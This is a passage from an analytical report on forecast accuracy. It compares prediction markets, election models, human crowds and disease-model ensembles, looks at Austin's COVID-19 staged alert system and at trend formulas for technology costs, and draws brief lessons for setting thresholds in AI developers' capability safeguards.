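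For example, suppose the price stays at $0.55 throughout a campaign and the candidate wins. One model gives the candidate a 50% chance every day. Another does the same except during the middle third of the campaign, when it gives 60%. The second model has the better average Brier score, 0.22 compared with 0.25. But its trader gains nothing from the temporary change in the forecast, because they buy and sell at the same price. Both traders end the campaign betting against the candidate at $0.45 a contract and lose their whole stake.

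The result also depends on how much risk the researchers assume the trader will take. Sethi and colleagues found that the ranking of forecasters did not change over a wide range of assumptions. *Evaluating Prediction Mechanisms* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, applied the test to the 2020 and 2022 elections.

In 2024, no model beat the market on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in lower-profile races. According to Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling*, Polymarket did particularly badly in the congressional races, which the researchers attribute partly to low trading volumes.

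Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who worked on The Economist's model, calls the study in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* "a sample of size 1" in a blog post, because all its daily data come from one national election. A single design choice could also have changed the ranking. The Economist's team chose a simpler approach over one proposed by a colleague, Ben Goodrich, which Gelman is fairly sure would have scored better.

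Gelman expects markets to do better than models with one-of-a-kind information. For example, traders were already betting on Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 race while the models had no way to include it. He expects models to do better with numerical data that arrive regularly. When a surprising poll of Iowa appeared days before the election, a model could calculate how far it should shift the forecast in Iowa and in similar states, which doesn't come naturally to people. He advises bettors to start from the market's odds and use the change in the models to judge how much to adjust those odds after a new poll.

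### Scores for the markets and models of 2024

Crane and Strumpf defend markets against their critics, using trading data from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. They calculated average daily Brier scores for the final month of the 2024 campaign, or for as much of it as Kalshi's contracts were open:

| Forecaster | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
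| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Betfair exchange | 0.176 | 0.191 | – | – |
| UK bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

All five markets beat all three models on the presidency because the models gave Trump an average chance of 50 or 51%, four of the markets gave him 57 to 60%, and he won. Had Harris won, Polymarket would have scored worse than the models, at about 0.35 against about 0.25. The scores cover thirty days of forecasts but reflect only one disagreement and one outcome. The battleground states add little evidence, since Trump won all seven.

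In the House races, the statistical model did better than the market, the opposite of the presidential result. Kalshi opened its district contracts only six days before the election, and traders staked just $236,000 on all 24, compared with $47.5 million on the presidential contests in individual states. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's House forecasts would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked against Kalshi. The same strategy on the presidency would have lost 92 cents per dollar. In the Senate races, traders who followed either available model would have come within a few cents of breaking even. Crane and Strumpf say the House sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from a bad week. The House result does agree with what Sethi and colleagues found on a different exchange over three months.

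Clinton and Huang reach a less favourable conclusion about markets in *Prediction Markets?*. They analysed more than 2,500 political markets on Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the correct outcome, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

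These percentages are hard to interpret. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) explains that they measure only whether a market did better than chance, so a price of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. If the favourite in every market traded at 67%, even a perfectly calibrated exchange would be right only 67% of the time. The exchanges also listed different contests, which makes their percentages hard to compare. In Georgia and Wisconsin, where Crane and Strumpf could compare PredictIt and Kalshi on the same days, Kalshi was slightly more accurate (0.182 against PredictIt's 0.193).

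Clinton and Huang's evidence that the markets were inefficient is more troubling. In an efficient market, identical contracts should cost the same everywhere, because traders can otherwise make a riskless profit. During the final month before the election, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 59.5 cents and Kalshi's about 57. At those prices, a trader could have bought Trump on Kalshi for $0.57 and bet against him on Polymarket for $0.405, spending $0.975 for a certain $1 before fees. Clinton and Huang found that such opportunities peaked in the last two weeks. They also found that a price rise one day was often followed by a fall the next, a sign that traders were reacting to the market's own movements as well as to political news.

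A gap of two or three points matters more for a rule with a fixed cutoff than for an election bettor. At those average prices, a rule set to trigger when Trump's chance passed 58% would have triggered on Polymarket but not on Kalshi.

### Unrepresentative traders and long-shot bias

Crane and Strumpf found that 86% of Kalshi's election traders were male and half were under 30. Critics argued in 2024 that the markets favoured Trump because their traders were mostly young men, but most of the money came from strongly Democratic areas, and 60% of it went on Republican positions. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris, but those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their bets showed no relation to the politics of where they lived.

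This pattern supports the marginal-trader hypothesis that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. In Crane and Strumpf's model, the bias in a price is how far traders differ from voters multiplied by how much traders' beliefs depend on their own politics, so the price is unbiased if either is zero. Traders' beliefs seem to depend more on their politics where the exchange limits bets. On PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, registered Democrats in 2016 put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%.

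A trader may place large bets to move a market's price. In 2012, according to Undark, a single trader placed a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney on the exchange Intrade, perhaps for this purpose, and lost nearly $4 million in two weeks.

Market prices also tend to be too high for unlikely outcomes, an error known as long-shot bias. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien documented it in US election markets in 2008. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that political prices are persistently too close to 50%, so underdogs win less often than their prices imply and favourites win more often.

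One cause is that betting ties up money. A trader who pays $0.97 to bet against an event a year away earns $0.03 if it does not happen. That is a return of about 3%, and a savings account may pay as much. Few people will therefore bother to push the price of the event below $0.03, even if they think it is nearly impossible.

In principle, readers can correct for this bias. With a = 1.5, the formula that the Good Judgment Project used to push averages away from 50% would turn a price of 10% into just under 4% and a price of 70% into 78%. But the right value of a has to be estimated from similar past markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that the bias varies with subject, time remaining and trade size, and that short-term weather markets err in the opposite direction.

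### Markets before and after polling

Betting markets in New York correctly predicted nearly every presidential election between 1884 and 1940, Crane and Strumpf note. Most of these elections took place before modern polling began in the 1930s. Erikson and Wlezien found in 2012 that markets had predicted elections no better than polls since then, Undark reports. Markets may therefore be most valuable where nobody collects good public data.

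Later comparisons have been mixed. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared polls and market prices from the 2008 elections after correcting both for known biases, and found that markets did better early in the campaign and in uncertain races. *Was Nate Silver the most accurate 2012 election pundit* scored 2012 forecasts and found that Intrade was not among the leaders and that many of its state contracts had never traded. In 2020, according to *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, The Economist's model gave high probabilities to the wrong outcomes in Florida and North Carolina, while PredictIt's prices implied too much uncertainty about Minnesota and New Hampshire.

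Some comparisons make markets look better by testing them against polls instead of statistical models. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) found that Polymarket predicted the 2024 result better than polls did, particularly in swing states. But a poll measures how people intend to vote on the day they answer. A statistical model turns that into a probability of winning, so it is the fairer comparison.

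### How many elections it would take

Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood have argued that judging presidential forecasts may take decades. An example from 2024 shows how little one result can do to separate two forecasts. *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* starts from a 90% probability that Metaculus, a forecasting site that does not use money, was right to give Trump about a 50% chance, and Polymarket wrong. If Polymarket's figure was 60%, a Trump victory was 1.2 times as likely under its forecast as under Metaculus's. His victory therefore reduces the odds in favour of Metaculus from 9:1 to 7.5:1, and the probability from 90% to 88%.

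The same method gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to identify the better forecaster. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives a candidate a 60% chance in every election and a rival always gives 50%. Starting from even odds, it would take about 150 presidential elections, or 600 years, for the evidence to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1. If the better forecaster correctly gives 90% instead, it would take about eight elections, or roughly three decades.

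State and congressional races provide more outcomes, but these are not fully independent because the same polling error affects many of them. Rajiv Sethi, the economist who led the profit-test studies, told Undark that across a larger range of events "the jury is still out on the accuracy of markets versus models".

### The midterms of November 2026

Two days before the 2026 midterms, polls and markets agreed that the Democrats would do well. In *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026), several political scientists said that market prices largely reflect the polls, so both could easily be wrong together. Markets had already had upsets that year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). A list of misses is weak evidence against markets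 without a count of the successes, since an exchange that prices hundreds of elections accurately will still have some upsets.

The Democrats won both chambers in 2026, and this time the leading models had been more confident of that result than the markets. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) gives the final forecasts. Morris's own model, FiftyPlusOne, put the Democrats' chances at 98% in the House and 79% in the Senate. Silver Bulletin gave 96% and 82%, Polymarket 94.5% and 76%, and Kalshi 94% and 75.5%. Other models did worse than the markets, and The Economist's put the Democrats' chances in the Senate at about even.

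Morris adds that his model beat Kalshi on control of both chambers on each of the last 95 days. This is less evidence than the number of days suggests, because his forecast was more favourable to the Democrats than Kalshi's throughout, and they won. The markets' month-long lead in 2024 arose in the same way. Long-shot bias may explain part of the gap in the House, where the markets' 94% was closer to 50% than the best models' figures were.

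The results for individual races are different. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket with Silver's model in 415 House districts on the day before the election. Polymarket scored 0.0249 and the model 0.0285, where lower is better. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because McClure's method treats districts as independent and the three biggest differences were all in North Carolina. In 289 districts the two scores were almost identical. Still, Polymarket's result differs from the pattern in 2024, when models had the advantage in House races.

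In the Senate races, a selected crowd did better than an open market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a score of 0.086 for its superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket over 16 races, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. A Republican win there would raise the scores to 0.108 and 0.130. Iowa was the only state where the two favoured different candidates. The superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance there, and Polymarket gave 43%. In Kansas, a week before the election, the superforecasters gave the eventual winner 52% and Polymarket gave 38%, but Polymarket then rose to 53%. Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chose the comparison, as Morris did for his model, and 16 races is a small sample. But the result fits the earlier finding from geopolitical tournaments that the choice of forecasters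 matters more than how their opinions are combined.

### From elections to AI thresholds

Trading volume would probably matter for AI contracts too. A contract on whether a developer's next model will reach a "Critical" level in biology would attract few traders besides specialists, so it would resemble a contract on a House race more than one on the presidency. Kalshi's House contracts drew about $10,000 each in 2024, and their prices scored little better than a forecast of 50% for every race. A developer that wanted a useful price would probably have to pay people to trade, or recruit forecasters with good records.

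Gelman's division of labour between statistical models and betting markets should also apply to AI safeguards. A formula works well on regular numerical data, such as the test scores that come with every new AI model. But a formula fitted to those scores cannot predict a new training method or a sudden change in a company's plans, while traders can react as soon as they hear of one.

AI forecasting lacks other strengths of election forecasting. Pollsters ask nearly the same question every week, and modellers can check past answers against past results. AI benchmarks change as models master them, and a high score indicates danger less directly than a voter's stated intention indicates a vote. Elections also have a fixed date, so forecasters only have to predict who will win, whereas a developer mainly wants to know when a model will reach a capability threshold. A market on that question would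 need contracts with different deadlines, and the distant ones would tie up traders' money for years.

Finally, an exchange can pay out on an election after officials certify the winner, but whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can remain in dispute long after the tests, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A contract on that threshold would need a judge, and if the judge were Anthropic, traders would be forecasting the company's announcement.

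## Epidemics: human forecasters against disease models in real time

During the COVID-19 pandemic, crowds of human forecasters and computer models of disease forecast the same quantities on the same dates, and the outcomes were known within weeks. This makes epidemics a cleaner test than elections, where exchanges listed different contests and one presidential result could decide the ranking. Over the whole pandemic, crowds and models were about equally accurate. Both were least accurate when the epidemic changed direction, which is when officials most needed a warning.

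### Forecast hubs

Most of the evidence comes from forecast hubs, public collections to which research teams submit forecasts in a standard format before a deadline. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* explains that before hubs became common, modellers predicted different quantities and measured their errors differently, so officials struggled to tell which model to use. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and of cases that July. Researchers set up similar hubs for Germany and Poland, and later for Europe as a whole.

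On the German and Polish hub, teams submitted forecasts every Monday for each of the next four weeks. Each forecast had 23 quantiles. A 95% quantile of 60,000 cases, for example, means the team gave a 95% chance to 60,000 cases or fewer. Weeks ended on Saturdays, so a "two-week" forecast was for the week ending 12 days later. Everyone answered the same questions with the same public data, and the questions were chosen before the outcomes were known.

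### How a disease model produces a forecast

A mechanistic model represents how infections cause further infections. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) used a simple one called a renewal model. This model estimates the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and multiplies recent infections by that number to predict new ones. It then accounts for the delay between infection and a reported test result.

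Suppose there are 10,000 new infections, and each person infects 1.2 others in about five days. The model predicts 12,000 new infections after five days and 14,400 after ten. It holds the reproduction number constant, so the forecast continues the latest exponential trend. If a lockdown cuts the reproduction number to 0.8, there will be only 6,400 new infections after ten days, less than half the forecast.

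Other teams used statistical models, which extrapolate patterns in the data without representing transmission. A hub combines all the models into an ensemble, usually by taking the median of each quantile, so a single outlying model has little influence. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, recombined models from the European hub and found that accuracy usually improved fastest as the ensemble grew from two models to four. Choosing the models with the best recent scores gave no clear advantage over using them all.

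An ensemble of disease models is hard for a crowd of forecasters to beat because it also partly reflects the combined judgment of many people. Modellers choose the assumptions and often adjust a model when its output looks implausible to them.

### Cases and deaths in Germany and Poland

From October 2020 to March 2021, Bosse and colleagues collected weekly forecasts from volunteers through a web application that showed recent data and a default forecast repeating the last known value. Participants adjusted the central estimate and the width of the range around it. The researchers averaged these forecasts and compared the result with an ensemble of the hub's other models, about five in a typical week.

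Two weeks ahead, the crowd's weighted interval score, a measure of forecast error, was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases and 26% higher for deaths. The crowd scored better on cases and the ensemble scored better on deaths at every horizon from one to four weeks.

Bosse and colleagues suggest that this split reflects what each forecast depends on. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already tested positive. If 2% of people who test positive die, on average two weeks after the test, 50,000 cases this week imply about 1,000 deaths in two weeks' time. A model can calculate this more precisely than a person can guess it. Future cases depend on infections that have not happened yet, which in turn depend on behaviour and policy. A person who hears that the government is about to close restaurants can lower a forecast immediately, while most models do not adjust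 until the closure affects the data.

A comparison between two of the researchers' own models supports the part about deaths. The renewal model, which predicted deaths only from earlier deaths, had 1.79 times the ensemble's error. A second model, which predicted deaths from reported cases, had 1.22 times the ensemble's error. The second model beat the crowd one and two weeks ahead, when deaths depend largely on cases already recorded. Three and four weeks ahead, it also needed a forecast of cases, and the crowd did better.

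However, the crowd had only 32 people, mostly recruited at the researchers' own modelling centre, and the median forecast combined six opinions. Most participants dropped out after one submission, and the only two who submitted every week were study authors. The result is therefore better evidence about a handful of people close to the subject than about crowds in general.

These forecasters were also badly overconfident. Their 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. They still got the better score because their central estimates were good, but an official who treated the top of the range as a worst case would have had far too little protection. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) found the same combination in a small influenza study, where experts came closer than a simple model to predicting which strain would dominate,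 but their estimates varied less than the model's.

### Does the split hold up elsewhere?

In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues repeated the comparison over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021, using a public tournament with small cash prizes and 90 participants. Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly, or forecast the reproduction number and let a model calculate cases and deaths from it. The table shows the crowd's error two weeks ahead divided by the model ensemble's, so figures below 1 mean the crowd was more accurate.

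| Crowd forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, 2020–21 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, direct forecasts only | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| UK, both methods combined | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, direct forecasts only, log scale | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| UK, both methods combined, log scale | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In the direct forecasts, the crowd did slightly worse on cases and better on deaths, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Thirteen weeks are too few to rule out the earlier pattern. The combined crowd forecast was also one of the roughly ten forecasts in the UK ensemble, which made the crowd and ensemble forecasts more alike.

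Whether the crowd or the ensemble ranks higher on cases also depends on the scale used for scoring. On the ordinary scale, forecasting 200,000 cases when the true number is 300,000 counts as an error a hundred times as large as forecasting 2,000 when the true number is 3,000. On a logarithmic scale the two errors count almost equally, because both forecasts are a third too low. The ordinary scale therefore gives most weight to the weeks around the peak, when the ensemble's lower forecasts overshot by less than the crowd's. The log scale gives more weight to the weeks before the peak, when the ensemble underestimated growth by more than the crowd did. Errors during the growth phase probably matter more for an early warning, which favours the crowd. But the ensemble scored better on both scales for forecasts four weeks ahead.

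UK cases peaked in mid-July, and both the crowd and the models later predicted a fall in deaths that did not happen. Vaccines had weakened the link between cases and deaths, and the football championship that summer had probably shifted infections towards younger people. A formula based on the old link loses its advantage when the link changes like this. Participants who forecast the reproduction number could not change the model's assumed death rate, and their error on deaths was 2.1 times the ensemble's.

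Professional experience made little difference in the UK. For cases, the 21 self-described experts had an error 6% higher than the whole crowd's, and the non-experts had one 7% higher. For deaths, the experts did better than the non-experts on the ordinary scale but worse on the log scale.

A larger American crowd did well at forecasting deaths. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, surveyed 404 people from two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, once a month from January to June 2021. The crowd's central forecasts of deaths were off by 7% on average, compared with 10% for the US hub ensemble. Their average errors on cases were nearly equal, at 33.5% for the crowd and 32.8% for the ensemble. The crowd was closer on four of the six death forecasts, but if the two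 were equally accurate, it would do at least that well by chance about a third of the time.

*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same surveys more strictly. It excluded human forecasts made after the hub's deadline and scored each forecast's whole range as well as its centre. The crowd and the ensemble again performed similarly. The ensemble did better on deaths when the researchers weighted forecasters by past accuracy. Adding human forecasts to the models helped with cases but mostly not with deaths. Cases and deaths were falling for most of those six months, so the surveys provide little evidence about forecasting a surge.

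The studies support only half of the original explanation. Deaths were easier to forecast because earlier data helped predict them, but people could use those data too. Codi and colleagues suggest that their participants learned how cases, hospital admissions and vaccinations relate to deaths. The same participants had few such signals for the prevalence of new variants, and their forecasts of it were off by 57% on average. Having a leading indicator seems to matter more than whether a person or a model uses it.

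### Failures at turning points

None of the methods predicted Germany's November 2020 peak. The renewal model overshot furthest because it kept extending exponential growth, while the crowd and the ensemble overshot by less. Once cases began to fall, the crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. The crowd may have adapted quickly because participants knew about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and a change in testing rules. In the UK, both the crowd and the models overshot the July 2021 peak and predicted far too many cases for the next three weeks.

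*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of cases. At state level, only seven of 22 sets of forecasts beat a baseline that repeated last week's number with a wide range around it. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Forecasts were typically too low when cases were rising and too high when cases were falling. Confident predictions of an increase were most often for weeks in which cases were already peaking.

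Only three of the 26 models in the study assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. The most reliable forecasts came from LNQ-ens1, a machine-learning ensemble whose team adjusted the weights of its component models by hand each week. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the manual adjustments caused its success, and the ensemble's team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

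The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published the hub's case forecasts since August 2020. It stopped on 22 December 2021 because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% range in most places, even one week ahead. Death forecasts had a better record, and most teams beat the baseline on them. But deaths come weeks after infections, so even an accurate forecast of deaths may arrive too late to be useful.

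Replacing the models with a crowd would not have solved the problem. In *Utility of human judgment ensembles during times of pandemic uncertainty*, Venkatramanan, Cambeiro and colleagues followed 129 Metaculus forecasters through the first Omicron wave, from November 2021 to March 2022. The crowd's case forecasts were about as accurate as the US hub ensemble's, and both underestimated the surge. Some questions also capped the answers forecasters could give, and cases rose above the cap. In the final round, the crowd missed a new surge from later Omicron variants and misjudged the date of the next peak by 84 days, the largest error the question allowed.

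Experts can make forecasts before anyone has built a good model. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed infectious disease modellers from February to May 2020, when few models produced public forecasts. But those early forecasts could be far too low. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* reports that in mid-March, 18 experts gave an 80% range of 7,061 to 24,180 reported US cases by 22 March. The actual count was 33,404. For 29 March, the top of the range was 81,500 and the actual count was 139,061.

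An earlier comparison also casts doubt on the idea that human judgement is most valuable when a threat is new. David Farrow and colleagues, whose work Bosse and colleagues summarise, found that people beat computer models at forecasting two seasons of US influenza, which was familiar to them, but did slightly worse than the models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, which had hardly occurred in the Americas before.

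### Forecasting whether an outbreak will cross a threshold

The forecasts most similar to those a safeguard rule would use come from a study of Ebola. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts during the last months of the 2018–20 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The experts estimated the probability that a health zone, a small administrative area, would report at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases in the following month.

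The researchers compared these probabilities with two models fitted to the previous 60 days of cases. Both models predicted new cases in a zone from recent cases there and in other zones. In the first, a gravity model, another zone's influence grew with the two zones' populations and shrank with the distance between them. The second used only cases in the zone itself and in neighbouring zones.

The experts' average and the models had similar Brier scores. The experts were more biased at the two-case threshold, where they repeatedly gave high probabilities to zones that then reported no cases. For example, they gave Mandima a 72% chance of reaching the threshold in December, and it had no cases. The models also tended to rank the zones by risk more accurately, which matters if a response team can visit only a few of them.

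The experts made a more serious mistake in January, when they gave Beni a 0% chance of reaching 20 cases and it reported 22. A rule based on their forecast would have failed to trigger at any cutoff above 0%. The outbreak was declining throughout the study, so the study offers little evidence on how either method would have handled rapid growth.

### The staged alert system in Austin

Austin, Texas, used an observed number as its trigger, the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. Researchers used a disease model to decide how high that number could safely go, so city officials did not need a forecast of the next turning point to act.

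Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe the system, which Austin adopted in May 2020, in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*. They chose admissions because case counts rose and fell with the amount of testing, and deaths lagged infections by about three weeks. The system had five stages. The researchers modelled the upper four, which ran from blue (few restrictions) through yellow and orange to red (stay at home).

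The researchers calculated the trigger levels in three steps:

- They simulated the epidemic 300 times, with random variation in how the virus spread. Austin's own hospital data provided estimates of how far each stage would reduce transmission, from 51% in blue to 78% in red.
- They gave each day in a stage a cost: 1 for blue, 10 for yellow, 100 for orange and 1,000 for red. One day of red therefore cost as much as ten days of orange.
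- They searched for the trigger levels with the lowest expected cost that also kept COVID-19 patients within the city's 331 intensive care beds in at least 95% of simulations.

In the October 2020 version, the resulting thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The city would have to stay in each stage for at least two weeks.

Yang and colleagues then tested several rules on 300 new simulations. Under their own rule for Austin, demand for beds exceeded capacity in 2.7% of simulations, and the median time in red was 14 days. Under a rule based on France's, which depended on the share of intensive care beds already occupied, demand exceeded capacity in 38% of simulations, with 39 days in red. By the time the beds were filling, many of the next patients had already caught the virus. Under a stricter rule from the Harvard Global Health Institute, based on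 new cases, demand never exceeded capacity, but there were 42 days in red. The test favours the Austin rule because the researchers designed that rule for the same simulated epidemic and goals.

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The 95% guarantee had assumed a fixed number of beds, so it did not cover the risk of losing some. The researchers recalculated and lowered the triggers for orange and red. Austin entered red on 23 December, and the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January, 20 days later.

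By late March 2021, Austin's Travis County had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's Harris County. It is hard to know how much of this difference came from the alert system, because counties differ in age, wealth and health, and the stages had little legal force. Fox 7 Austin reported in *Austin-Travis County moves back to Stage 4 of risk-based guidelines* that the stages were guidelines for individuals and did not change the rules for businesses. Clark-Madison (2020) reported in *With COVID-19 Cases Surging, City Moves to Stage 4 Alert* that when the city first moved to orange in June 2020, officials could only appeal to residents because they had lost the power to threaten enforcement. Two of those officials, the mayor and the interim health authority, also co-wrote the study that judges the system a success.

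Austin's trigger levels, like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, depended on an estimate of how quickly things could get worse. The city could base its estimate on months of local data, including how the virus spread under different restrictions. An AI developer has only a few generations of models to judge how much better the next one might be.

Austin's trigger levels also needed regular checking. The University of Texas at Austin's *Healthcare Projections Following a Return to COVID-19 Alert Stage 2* (May 2021) estimated that relaxing from yellow to blue on 7 April would have carried a 48% chance of running out of intensive care beds. Waiting until later in the month would have cut the risk to as little as 3%. After the more contagious Delta variant arrived, Arslan, Morton and colleagues (2021) tested the levels again and warned that November that the existing threshold for returning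 to the lowest stage might no longer prevent a surge. In March 2022, Austin replaced the stages with the CDC's national system of three community levels (Bencivengo, 2022, *Austin Public Health Introduces New Risk-Based Guidelines to Align with CDC Recommendations*).

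## Technology costs: trend formulas tested on past data and against experts

Technology costs are close to a best case for explicit models because they have a clear unit, often fall at a fairly steady rate, and may appear in public records for decades. Researchers have tested simple trend formulas on thousands of hindcasts, in which a formula fitted to early data predicts later costs that are already known. For energy technologies, the formulas did better than panels of experts, although both predicted slower declines than occurred.

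### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described computer chips, on which Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors would double every two years. In its generalised form, the cost y of a technology falls exponentially with time t:

y = B e^(−rt)

Here B is the starting cost and r is the rate of decline. A cost that falls 10% a year halves in about six and a half years.

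Theodore Wright proposed the other main formula in 1936, for aircraft. In Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production x, the total number of units ever made:

y = B x^(−w)

Every doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

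Moore's law and Wright's law make the same forecast if production grows exponentially. Suppose a cost falls 10% a year and cumulative production doubles every three years. Each doubling then comes with a 27% fall in cost (0.9³ is 0.73), so forecasting by years or by doublings gives the same result. The forecasts diverge only when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production starts doubling every 18 months, Moore's law still predicts a 27% fall over the next three years, while Wright's law predicts a 47% fall because there are two doublings.

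Moore's law predicts a technology's cost from the date alone, while Wright's law requires a forecast of future production. AI developers can similarly extrapolate test scores by date or by training compute.

### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these two laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. For each year in the data, the researchers fitted the six formulas to the earlier data and predicted costs in later years.

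| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
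| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors; left out of the final ranking |

The Nordhaus formula, which combines Moore's law and Wright's law, fitted past data well but forecast badly. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a short record isn't enough to separate their effects. This is an example of overfitting, where an extra variable helps a formula match random variation in past data but makes its forecasts worse.

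The other five formulas were about equally accurate. Their forecasts were typically off by about 10% one year ahead, by a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and by a factor of about three twenty years ahead. Errors varied roughly ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's costs are than from choosing the best formula.

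Agreement between the two main laws also provides little reassurance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging their forecasts removes little of the error.

### From a trend line to a probability

A line through past costs gives a single number for each future year. Anyone deciding when to act also needs to know how likely the cost is to cross a threshold earlier or later than the line does. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out these probabilities by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

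this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change. In a random walk, an unusually good or bad year has a permanent effect, because the next year starts from where the last one ended. Forecasting from a fitted line instead means assuming that costs return to the line after every shock.

To forecast h years ahead, take the latest log cost and add h times the average past change. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, and the average comes from n past changes, the expected squared error is:

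K²(h + h²/n)

The first term, h, comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from misjudging the drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging n past changes, and that average has a variance of K²/n. Projecting it h years ahead multiplies the average by h and its variance by h². The second term is the larger one when the forecast covers a longer period than the past record.

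The table shows the typical error, in multiples of K, for a short record and a long one.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

A short record also gives a poor estimate of K. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error by (n − 1)/(n − 3), which doubles it for five past changes but adds 7% for 33.

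Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, using six years of data for each forecast. Across 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, errors grew with the horizon at about the expected rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula predicted. This seems to be because shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. With one extra parameter for this persistence, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon. The match is less impressive because the researchers chose the parameter's value to fit those same errors, though one value had to fit all 20 horizons. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

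Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The log cost of milk production in the United States fell by 0.02 a year, with shocks of about 0.02. For transistors the figures were 0.50 and 0.24, and for DNA sequencing 0.84 and 0.83. If AI follows the same pattern, forecasts of its rapid progress need wide ranges.

### A worked example with solar modules

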